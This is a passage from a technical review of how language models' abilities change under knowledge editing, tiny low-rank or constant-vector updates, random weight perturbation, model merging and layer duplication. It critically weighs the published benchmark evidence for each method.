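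With normalisation, early edits can help later ones. UltraEdit and RLEdit did better on the second half of a 20,000-edit sequence when they had already made the first half. The benefit seems to come from better estimates of the mean and spread. When StableEdit used 100 examples to set these statistics without editing any weights, its scores differed from those with the full warm-up by an average of 0.52 points.

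### What the stability proof assumes

Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each update has a bounded expected size and updates for unrelated facts become nearly orthogonal. The main assumptions are:

- The edits are independent random draws from one fixed distribution.
- The gradients change smoothly as the weights change, and they vary to some extent in every direction.
- The true mean and spread of the gradients settle down, with the change at step *t* shrinking faster than 1/*t*.

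The last assumption is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe the true mean directly. Ma and colleagues show that their running estimates change less and less, but a running mean does this almost automatically. If the batches are equal in size, the batch at step 5,000 counts for only 1/5,000 of the mean, so the estimate would appear to settle even if the true mean kept changing.

Bounded updates can also add up to a large change. If *T* orthogonal updates each have size *U*, their sum has size *U√T*. Two million edits in batches of 100 make 20,000 updates, so the total would be about 141 times the size of one update. That is far less than the 20,000 times it would be if every update pointed in the same direction, but the total still grows with each update. Orthogonal updates can interfere with each other too. Two edits that respond to the same input but move its output in perpendicular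 directions are orthogonal, yet the second still changes the result of the first.

The experiments support part of the account. On GPT-J, the cosine similarity between successive updates was near zero with normalisation and moved away from zero without it. A test on Mistral-7B is less convincing, because StableEdit's edits barely changed the model once normalisation was removed. The score on new answers fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which Ma and colleagues describe as a dramatic collapse, but the unedited model also scores 39.1%, and the other four scores match the unedited model's to within 0.03 points. The step size of 10⁻⁶ may have been too small for gradients without normalisation, and a larger one might have worked better.

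### How much survives at scale

The largest test with detailed scores used 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a set of questions based on real changes to Wikidata. Each cell shows the score before any edits and after StableEdit made all of them.

| Model | New answers | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.1% → 74.5% | 38.2% → 67.8% | 41.6% → 56.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.9% → 72.4% | 35.5% → 66.9% | 38.9% → 53.8% |
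| GPT-J | 30.0% → 71.5% | 29.1% → 65.0% | 32.6% → 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.0% → 69.2% | 30.4% → 63.0% | 34.5% → 54.1% |

Scores on new answers thus end at around 70 to 75%, and a few points lower when the question is reworded. Ma and colleagues also ran up to 2 million edits on UltraEditBench, another collection based on Wikidata. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the performance of all three normalised methods held roughly steady from 50,000 edits onward. But on WikiBigEdit, UltraEdit's performance on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits.

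Evidence about general ability covers far fewer than 2 million edits. Ma and colleagues tracked five GLUE tasks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for up to 30,000 edits. With StableEdit, the model's scores stayed close to those of the unedited model throughout, and with UltraEdit and RLEdit they also largely held up. This is a big improvement on the early methods, but GLUE consists of short classification tasks and could miss damage to the model's ability to do mathematics, write programs or give long answers.

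### Whether the tests flatter the methods

An edit can pass a test and still fail in ordinary use. Gupta and colleagues edited facts using questions from ZsRE, then took the successful edits and had the model complete a sentence about the same fact. About 70% of the time, it didn't give the edited answer. One edit made GPT-2 XL answer 1904 when asked for Martha Neumark's birth year, but the model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

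Tests of unrelated facts can miss a collapse. Yang and colleagues describe an edit to GPT-2 XL that attributed an Apple product to Microsoft. The edited model passed the check on unrelated facts but scored only 54.6% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing gives 50%. Another edit failed the same check but left the PIQA score unchanged at 70.8%. Averages can also hide collapses when only 1 edit in 250 causes one.

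Another problem is that scores on unrelated questions in the WikiBigEdit table rose, whereas a method that only preserved existing knowledge would have left them unchanged. Half a million edits in question-and-answer form probably also taught the models the benchmark's expected answer format. The FEVER results suggest a similar effect. Unedited Mistral-7B scored 0.4% on FEVER's true-or-false judgements, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was probably not giving the expected labels at all. After StableEdit it scored 98.4%, and some of that gain must come from using the right labels.

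Scores also depend on how a test matches answers. Suppose the right answer is "New York City" and the model would have written "Los Angeles". If the test supplies "New" before asking for the second word and "New York" before asking for the third, the model may get "York" and "City" right and score two out of three. Ma and colleagues accept that token-matching scores may not fully capture whether an edit worked. They cite *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), which re-examines how researchers evaluate editing, and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), which is about "surface compliance" in language models.

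A model can also lose the ability to use edited facts while still recalling them. After 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 63.2% on the edited facts, but its score on questions that combined two facts fell to 0.01%, from 26.4% before editing.

### Preserving ability and raising it

These repairs aim to keep a model as capable as it was before the edits. Ma and colleagues, for example, hoped that GLUE scores would stay the same. StableEdit, however, raised Mistral-7B's score on questions combining two facts from 29.9% to 37.2% after 17,000 edits. Over the same edits, its score on reworded single-fact questions rose from 38.2% to 72.6%. The model had many more of the necessary facts available, so the smaller rise on combined questions doesn't show that it became better at reasoning.

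AlphaEdit's projection would make general gains especially hard, because it keeps the edited layer's output fixed for the keys that ordinary text commonly produces. To improve at mathematics or programming in general, a model would probably have to process many of those common inputs differently.

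## How can a very small weight change produce a large gain?

Researchers who edit a model's stored facts try not to disturb the activation patterns that ordinary text produces. Those who want broader gains change how the model handles these patterns, which takes surprisingly few numbers. In most cases the model could probably already do the task, and the change made it more reliable. But the small size of a change doesn't by itself prove that the ability was already there.

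### Thirteen trained numbers

An ordinary LoRA can't be very small. Even at rank 1 it needs a new column and a new row for every matrix it adapts, which comes to about 3 million numbers in Llama3-8B. Morris and colleagues got down to 13 with a method called TinyLoRA, which reuses directions that each matrix already contains. It begins with singular value decomposition (SVD), a way of splitting a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered from strongest to weakest. TinyLoRA takes the strongest *r* pieces (two, in the main experiments) and adds a new mixture of them to the matrix:

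*W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ*

- *U* and *V* hold the directions of the strongest pieces, and *Σ* holds their strengths. All three come from *W* and stay fixed.
- Each *P* is a random *r*-by-*r* matrix, which also stays fixed.
- *v₁* to *v_u* are the only numbers that training adjusts.

For example, if *W* has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), then *U* and *V* are identity matrices and the strengths are 3 and 1. If the single *P* has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), setting *v₁* to 0.1 adds a matrix with rows (0, 0.3) and (0.1, 0) to *W*, so one trained number changes two of the four entries. In a real network, *U* and *V* contain few zeros, so one number can change almost every entry.

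With one number per adapted matrix, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needs 196 numbers. TinyLoRA reduces this total by having several matrices share a number. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes.

Morris and colleagues give two GSM8K baselines for this model, 76% and 88.2%. The lower one is also the score their table lists for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. If the higher one is right, GSM8K left little room for improvement, since full fine-tuning reached only 91.7%. Harder tests are more informative, and Morris and colleagues trained on difficult competition problems for these.

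| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 gave 87%. The first and last rows come from another group's evaluation, so differences in test conditions may account for part of the gap. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so a few lucky answers would noticeably change the score.

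### Why supervised fine-tuning needed larger updates

These results come from reinforcement learning (RL). When Morris and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K instead, the model reached 83% with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for RL. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

They hypothesize that RL can work with a much smaller update than supervised fine-tuning because the model has less information to absorb. In RL, a reward that marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit. With four answers per problem and three passes through 7,500 problems, that is at most 90,000 bits over the whole run. An example solution contains much more information, including incidental choices of wording. Supervised fine-tuning penalizes the model for failing to predict any part of it, and a 26-byte update is too small to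 store those details.

The two methods also differ in their training data, since RL trains the model on its own answers while the supervised runs used solutions from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward signal explains the gap.

They suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, which would make sense if they had more ability to bring out. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All of these experiments were in mathematics, so other subjects may need larger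 changes.

### Deleting part of a matrix

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced an earlier method, LASER (Layer-Selective Rank Reduction), which applies SVD to a chosen weight matrix, keeps the components with the largest singular values and deletes the rest. Sharma, Ash and Misra searched over which matrix to reduce and how much to remove. Some reductions made models answer more questions correctly, especially reductions to the MLPs of later layers.

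The deletion adds almost no information to the model beyond the choice of what to delete. The better answers must therefore depend on knowledge that the remaining weights already held but the deleted pieces had been interfering with. But someone still had to find a helpful deletion by testing many candidates on questions with known answers.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola wanted to know how common helpful changes are. They define the solution density as the chance that a random change improves a model's score by at least a margin *m*:

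*δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]*

Here *θ* is all the model's weights, *s* is the score on a task, and *ε* adds an independent random number to each weight. These numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005.

The density rose with model size. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of random copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K. On Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. A change that was as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one would match or beat the original about half the time, so the density of gains of at least five points is better evidence. That density also rose steadily with size.

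Gan and Isola turned their random search into a training method called RandOpt. It tests up to 5,000 noisy copies of the network on 200 sample problems, keeps the best 50, and takes their most common answer to each new question. RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard RL methods given the same amount of training computation. In the main comparison, however, RandOpt's 50 copies voted, while the RL-trained models gave one answer each. On Countdown, voting also raised the RL methods to about 79%. Keeping only the best copy worked substantially worse than keeping 50.

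The result is therefore a committee of models rather than one edited model. Gan and Isola recovered much of the gain in a single model by fine-tuning it on the committee's answers. This raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the committee. About three fifths of the committee's newly correct answers were only format fixes. The best copies are also specialists, so choosing them for mathematics doesn't produce a better model overall.

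Random search failed on networks without pretraining and did little for very small pretrained ones. Gan and Isola looked for the reason in a small network that predicts the next point on a curve:

- **Without pretraining,** random changes barely altered its predictions.
- **After training on many kinds of curve,** different changes made it continue the same curve in different ways, and some fitted a straight line well.
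- **After training only on straight lines,** it already predicted them almost perfectly, so random changes had nothing to improve.

Varied pretraining seems to create the behaviours that a random search then chooses among.

### The same gains without changing any weights

Gan and Isola concluded that large pretrained models have many task experts close to them in weight space. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains but questioned this explanation in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026). On Countdown, RandOpt raised Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to just one component of the first layer, such as a single attention matrix, gave at least 85% of that gain.

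Dufour and colleagues then froze the entire network and changed only the scores it gives to possible next tokens. For each "copy", they drew one random number per token and added it to that token's score, using the same numbers at every step and for every question. One copy might therefore be slightly more likely to begin a new line, and another to write an equals sign. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt.

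| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | One answer, no changes | RandOpt, 5,000 copies | Random output scores, 1,000 copies | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

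The last column gives the results when the unmodified model answers each question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the most common answer is taken. In a separate comparison with 5,000 copies for each method, random changes to the weights and random changes to the output scores did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Changing the output scores was significantly better on three and significantly worse on three.

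Small weight changes may work in much the same way. Dufour and colleagues approximated the effect of these changes as a simple shift in the output scores, and this reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which a weight change altered the model's top token. Voting alone was less effective on weaker models because the right answer was less often the most common one, so it mattered more to test the copies first and discard the unreliable ones.

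The voting results are strong evidence of latent ability. On MATH-500, the unmodified model's most common answer was right for 77.7% of problems, while a single answer was right for only 63.3%. A lucky guess is unlikely to become the most common of many answers.

These results also count against random search as a way of editing a model. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of selected copies into a single model, it scored 68.4% on Countdown and 62.0% on MATH-500, both close to the original model's scores. This is expected because averaging 50 independent random changes makes the noise about seven times smaller. Their experiments on language models stop at 7 billion weights, so they don't rule out useful experts near larger models, where Gan and Isola found the highest densities.

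### One constant vector per layer

A trained change can also be the same for every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained a "shift adapter", which adds one fixed vector per layer to the residual stream at every token. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy was 0.746 with the shift adapter, 0.745 with a rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the unedited models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trained parameters, while the LoRA has 9.2 million.

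Adding the same constant can affect different inputs differently because later layers aren't linear. Suppose a neuron outputs *x* − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.9 both give 0. If the model first adds 0.5 to each, the outputs become 0 and 0.4, so the two inputs now give different results. The difference comes from the existing network, since the constant contains no information about either input.

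Gröger and colleagues arrived at this design by taking trained LoRAs apart. If *z(x)* is the vector that a matrix receives for input *x*, and *μ* is its average over many inputs, then a LoRA with update *ΔW* adds

*ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW(z(x) − μ)*

The first term is the same for every input, and the second varies. The LoRAs kept 85% of their gains on the 17 tasks with only the constant term and 61% with only the varying term, so their contributions overlap.

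The constant term kept less of the gain when the models had to learn something arbitrary. It kept 92% on tasks they could already do, such as repeating the input. This fell to 84% on a cipher that replaced the first letter of a text by a fixed rule, and to 64% on a table that assigned an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet.

Even so, a shift adapter can store some new information if trained directly to do so. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on larger tables and found that the adapters held about 200 entries at most. A rank-1 LoRA answered 95% of the entries in a table of 500. The shift adapters only memorised the tables. After training on 8 of the 26 letters, they answered 28% of prompts that used those letters and 0.1% of prompts that used the others.

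Whether a shift adapter helps with a skill also depends on how far pretraining has gone. Gröger and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, a shift adapter raised accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. On science questions, neither the shift adapter nor a LoRA did better than always choosing the most common answer until after 105 billion tokens.

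The ability to write in non-Latin scripts went through an intermediate stage during training. After 9 billion tokens, a LoRA could make the model write in 40 to 42 of 42 scripts, but a shift adapter could do this for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two were about equal. So early in training, the LoRA supplied something that a constant shift could not.

The gains were limited to the trained task. A shift adapter raised accuracy by 12.4 points on that task and lowered it by 0.4 points on the other 16, the same drop that a random vector of equal size caused.

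### Does the change unlock an ability or create one?

A 26-byte change can store only as much as 26 characters of plain text, which is far too little to write out a method for solving competition problems, so nearly all the information behind TinyLoRA's gains must come from the pretrained weights. But a network might contain all the parts of a skill and still never combine them successfully, however many attempts it gets. A tiny change that connected those parts would create a new ability in the sense used here. To rule this out, researchers have to test what the unedited model can do with help.

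Ordinary benchmark scores, including TinyLoRA's, don't show how often the original model would have solved the same problems in many attempts. The same doubt applies to the edit that a language model made to Qwen3.5-0.8B. Most of Gröger and colleagues' tasks have a short list of possible answers, so repeated attempts wouldn't settle the matter there. With four options, a model guessing at random has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 tries.

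In their results on individual tasks, the shift adapter's largest gain was on DBpedia, where the model sorts articles into fixed topics. Accuracy rose from 0.511 to 0.985, probably in part because the model learned how the dataset uses its labels. On MedMCQA, a set of medical examination questions, accuracy rose only from 0.508 to 0.543. This fits the idea that small changes help a model use knowledge it already has but can't add much that it lacks.

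Worked examples in the prompt, however, did not reproduce the gains. On four of the tasks, four examples raised accuracy by an average of 7 points, while a LoRA raised it by 17. Gröger and colleagues also found that examples in the prompt change the network's internal vectors differently from a LoRA. Longer or better prompts might close the gap, but until someone shows this, the claim that the whole gain was latent goes beyond the evidence.

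The dispute extends to reinforcement learning (RL) in general, including runs that change every weight. The main evidence that RL only unlocks abilities a model already has comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that the original models overtook the RL-trained ones when both had many attempts. Du and colleagues (2026) support the same view with their finding that a small model could already solve all 29 problems it seemed to have learned through RL.

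The way RL works helps to explain this. In the basic method, the update for each answer is

*reward × gradient of the answer's log-probability*

If every answer the model tries gets zero reward, the update is zero too. RL needs some successes to build on, so it tends to make the model do more often what it already does occasionally.

But rewarding partial successes can help a model learn to solve problems it has never solved. Sun and colleagues first rewarded programs that passed only some of the tests, so their model could start improving before it had solved any of the robot puzzles it later mastered. The 32-billion-weight model never caught up with its RL-trained version on AIME problems, which is some evidence that RL can also extend what a model can solve in ordinary mathematics.

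The two sets of results are compatible. RL can create a new ability if intermediate rewards guide the model to it, but much of what it adds on standard mathematics benchmarks is reliability. The strongest case for a new ability came from a long training run, so it doesn't show that a tiny change could do the same. Training TinyLoRA on Sun and colleagues' puzzles would test this directly. If changing 13 numbers were enough to solve them, a tiny change could create a new ability as well as unlock an existing one.

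## Can parts of trained networks be recombined into a stronger one?

Random changes to a model's weights mostly cancel out when averaged, but changes from fine-tuning are more promising to combine because each set gives the model a skill. Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one without further training. It takes so little compute that hobbyists took it up widely. Akiba, Shing and colleagues reported in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) that merged models had come to dominate the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking.

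A merged model may beat its parents' average on every test without beating the best parent on any of them. Determining whether merging created new abilities or only transferred them from the parents requires comparing the merged model with the best parent on each test.

### Adding up what fine-tuning changed

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from:

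*τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)*

One can then add the vector back to the base model at any strength *λ*:

*θ(new) = θ(base) + λτ*

Setting *λ* to 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a value between 0 and 1 gives a weaker version of the change. A negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour, so someone could fine-tune a model to write insults and then subtract its task vector from the original model to discourage them. Adding several task vectors to the original model gives one model that can do all their tasks, sometimes better than the models fine-tuned for each.

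Two task vectors interfere when they change the same weight in opposite directions. In this example, models A and B come from the same base and have three weights each.

| Weight | Change in A | Change in B | Sum | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Second | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Third | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Both models needed a large change to the first weight, but the changes have opposite signs and nearly cancel when added, so the merged model may lose the skills that depended on them. The last column shows the result of TIES-Merging, which first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, removing the third row. For each remaining weight, it picks the direction with the larger total, which is positive for the first weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. The merged model therefore gets A's full change to the first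 weight and none of B's.

Another method, DARE, deletes a random share of the changes in each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90% of the changes, it multiplies the others by 10. Two task vectors thinned this way overlap on only about 1% of weights. *Model Merging* (2026) describes Fisher-weighted merging, which averages the models' values for each weight, counting each model in proportion to how much that weight matters for its task. If the first weight mattered nine times as much to A as to B, its merged change would be 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.66.

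These methods all depend on task vectors that mostly don't interfere with each other. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) states this assumption as the vectors being roughly orthogonal, which also helps long sequences of fact edits. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the internal vectors of a model with two task vectors are approximately the sum of those in two models with one each. But networks aren't linear, so a merged model can still behave in ways the sum doesn't predict.

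### Why the parents need a common ancestor

Subtracting or averaging two models' weights makes sense only if each weight has the same role in both. Suppose a network has two neurons and receives a number *x*, and let *f(x)* be *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A computes *f(x) − f(−x)*, which always equals *x*. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order and computes *−f(−x) + f(x)*, which also equals *x*. A's input weights are 1 and −1, and so are its output weights. In B, both pairs are −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks sets every weight to 0, so the merged network returns 0 for every input.

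Networks trained from different random starts can order their neurons differently in every layer. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to reorder the neurons, so merging normally uses models fine-tuned from the same base model. Akiba and colleagues suspect that very long fine-tuning can misalign the neurons even in these models.

### Searching for a good merge

Choosing the settings of a merge was largely guesswork until Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm to do it. To make a model that could do mathematics in Japanese, they merged one Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. The merge combined TIES with DARE and had six adjustable numbers, two per parent, which set how much of the parent's task vector to keep and how strongly to add it. The algorithm tried 1,000 combinations of these numbers,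 scored each on 1,069 translated GSM8K questions, and used the better ones to choose the next. Scoring them all required about a million answers, and *Model Merging* identifies this repeated evaluation as the method's main computational burden.

The same study also tried a second kind of merge, which leaves each layer's weights alone and changes the route through the layers. It lays out the combined 64 layers of two models three times in a row and searches for the best choice of which of the 192 slots to use. A layer may then receive input unlike anything it met in training, so the search also adjusts the scale of the signal between layers. The test used 250 other GSM8K questions in Japanese.

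| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese parent) | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (mathematics parent) | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Abel (mathematics parent) | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Merged weights, commonly used settings | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Merged weights, evolved settings | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Merged weights and rerouted layers | 55.2% | 66.2 |

The merged model beat its best parent by 25 points. Fine-tuning the parents on the same 1,069 questions reached at most 43.2%, so the search made better use of a small dataset than training did. On general Japanese tasks, the best merge gained about 4 points over the Japanese parent, and roughly half of that gain came from one of the suite's nine tasks, a mathematics test.

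The merged models did not get better at the mathematics itself, however. An answer counted as correct only if the reasoning was in Japanese, so a parent that solved the problem in English got no credit. WizardMath scores 83.2% on GSM8K in English, far above any merged model's score on the translated questions. Akiba and colleagues examined what rerouting had fixed in a larger pair of models. In one common case, the parent had reasoned correctly but in the wrong language. In the other, it had misread the Japanese or reasoned incorrectly.

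Most of this gain was probably latent by the test of giving the unedited model help, since translating the question would have let WizardMath solve it. A few questions required Japanese cultural knowledge as well as arithmetic, so translation might not have been enough for those. The merged models also solved some problems that all three parents had missed, but each parent had only one attempt.

### Adding reasoning to a specialist

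Merging is harder when one parent is a reasoning model, trained to write long chains of thought. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, combined a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. With TIES and DARE at recommended settings, the merged models wrote incoherent text and scored below 1% on GSM8K. They still appeared very safe on HarmBench, a test of harmful behaviour, because its automatic judge classified their incoherent output as harmless.

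ReasonAny uses gradients to choose which changes to copy. It selects the safety model's changes to the 5% of weights with the largest gradients, where a small adjustment affects the error most, and the reasoning model's changes to the 5% with the smallest. It then drops the changes to any weight selected from both models and adds the rest to the base model.

Yang and colleagues' method is unusual in favoring weights with small gradients. When they added only the 10% of reasoning-related weight changes with the smallest gradients to Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 83.2% on GSM8K, while adding those with the largest gradients made it collapse. They conclude that reasoning resides in the weights with small gradients. But changes to those weights also do the least damage, so the base model may simply have kept skills it already had.

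| Test | Safety parent | Reasoning parent | Plain task-vector sum | ReasonAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.4% | 87.2% | 62.2% | 86.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 60.0% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.6% | 76.6% | 41.4% | 64.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.7% | 52.5% | 62.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmfulness (lower is better) | 1.18 | 1.91 | 2.31 | 1.19 |

ReasonAny is much better than the plain sum and keeps nearly all of the safety parent's caution, but it is a compromise between its parents. On AIME, the hardest mathematics test here, it solved 10 of 30 problems, while the reasoning parent solved 18. It beat the best parent only on MMLU, by one point.

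Some of the figures may also be wrong. For each of the seven merging methods Yang and colleagues compared, this merge has the same MATH-500 score, to two decimal places, as a separate merge with a biomedical model. Different models would hardly ever match so exactly.

The two projects' results are consistent because their tests require different skills. Mathematics in Japanese needs skills from two parents, so a merged model that has both can beat either parent. AIME mostly needs the skill of one parent, and diluting that parent's weights lowers the score more than the other parent can raise it. Merging is therefore good at putting existing skills into one model, but there is much less evidence that it makes any single skill stronger.

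### Running the same layers twice

Recombination can also work within one model. In mid-2024, David Noel Ng reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard by running a block of seven middle layers twice in the language model Qwen2-72B. He changed no weights, as he stresses in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026). He chose the block using a few hard arithmetic questions and EQ-Bench, a test of judging emotions. Neither was among the leaderboard's six benchmarks, so the ranking tested the idea on tasks he had not used to choose the block.

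The proposed explanation for why repeating a layer helps is that a second pass can refine what the first left unfinished. Suppose the correct internal value is 8, the residual stream holds 0, and a layer always closes half the remaining gap. One pass gives 4 and a second gives 6. But if a layer instead adds 8, it reaches the correct value in one pass, and a second pass overshoots to 16. Repetition should therefore help in layers that improve an estimate and hurt in layers that convert text into internal vectors or back again.

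In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, his 2026 follow-up, Ng looked for this division in the newer, 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. He gave the model a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. In roughly layers 10 to 50, a sentence's internal vectors were closer to those of its translation than to those of the other sentence in the same language. These were also about the same layers that improved the model when he repeated them. Four sentences are a small sample, and the overlap doesn't show that the layers are refining anything.

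He tried every contiguous block, then combinations of blocks, and scored them on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotional scenarios. The best combination gained 0.240 when he added its gains on the two tests, each scored from 0 to 1. He then re-measured 397 of the leading candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios, and the best combined gain was 0.129. These four offered the best gain for their size:

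| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Gain in arithmetic | Gain in emotional judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

A drop like this is expected after picking the best of several thousand candidates on 32 questions, because the winner's score is partly luck. The new arithmetic questions were also a different mix, which may explain part of the drop. Even the 0.129 is probably a little high, because Ng used the larger tests to pick the winners from 397 candidates. The remaining gains are small in arithmetic and larger in emotional judgement, and require as little as 1.6% more computation.

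The table also shows that repeating layer 33 alone gives 87% of the best gain, which weakens Ng's earlier argument that middle layers form circuits that must run as a whole.

In the peer-reviewed study *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) found the benefit in early layers instead. They repeated single layers in four small Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, and tested them on ten reasoning tasks. Repeating one layer from the first tenth of the network raised scores by a relative 8.8% on average, so a score of 0.250 would become 0.272. Middle layers gave mixed results, and late layers often did harm. In brief trials, repeating the first layer raised scores by 8.4% in Pythia 6.9B and 6.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

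Eyal and colleagues also examined what changed inside Pythia 160M on a task of spotting the word that doesn't belong. With the first layer repeated, the related words attended less to the odd one, as one would hope. But they examined only questions that the altered model got right and the original got wrong, so the same shift might also occur where repetition does not help. Several of the tasks also have very few questions. On one with 50, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.44, or about three more correct answers.

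Ng's heatmaps show that repeating the earliest layers does damage, yet Eyal and colleagues saw the most benefit there. The models differ greatly in size and training, and the tests differ too, so both results may hold. *Transformer Layers as Painters*, which experiments on frozen Llama 2 models, found that repeating a layer is much worse than skipping it, and includes an appendix on why. No rule yet predicts which layers to repeat in a new model, so anyone using the method has to search again each time and then test the best version on questions not used in the search.

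## Can an algorithm be written into a network's weights without training?

An algorithm such as long multiplication can be written into a network without training if someone works out which weights would carry it out. Merging models and repeating layers, by contrast, reuse computations that training produced. Researchers first wrote algorithms into small transformers built from scratch, and in 2026 several did so in pretrained language models. Some of those models gained abilities they had lacked even with help, but only on narrow tasks with mostly fixed wording.

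### From a program to weights

RASP is a programming language whose basic operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations gather values from other tokens, as attention heads do, and others act on each token separately, as MLPs do. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a new transformer.

A yes-or-no decision takes only two neurons. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, give the formula that one recent compiler uses to test whether a whole number *z* has reached a threshold *θ*:

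*[z ≥ θ] = f(z − θ + 1) − f(z − θ)*

Here *f(a)* is *a* when *a* is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 if *z* has reached the threshold and 0 if it hasn't.

Addition needs this kind of test to find carries. In 48 + 53, the units add up to 11 and the tens to 9, so the total is 10 × 9 + 11 = 101. With a threshold of 100, the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1, so a 1 carries into the hundreds. If the total were 99, both neurons would output 0.

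An attention head can compute the total by taking a weighted average over earlier tokens. If the weight falls to a tenth with each step back, the average is proportional to the value of a number written in base 10. The blog post *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* also starts from the idea of using attention to sum values.

Numerical precision limits which algorithms can be written into a network's weights. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent every whole number only up to 256. The sum of two 20-digit numbers is far larger, so a circuit that adds them inside such a model has to split the addition into pieces or use a more precise format.

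### The smallest transformer that can add

Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random problems. It ranks networks with hand-coded weights separately from networks trained with a generic algorithm. In the April 2026 copy of its table, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62.

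A hand-coded entry proves that the architecture can represent addition, even if training would never find those weights. The trained entries are larger because gradient descent must also be able to reach working weights from a random start. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) calls the difference a discoverability gap and reports a trained adder with 57 parameters. It attributes the extra size partly to softer carry thresholds, which take more parameters to approximate, and to normalisation weights that training needed.

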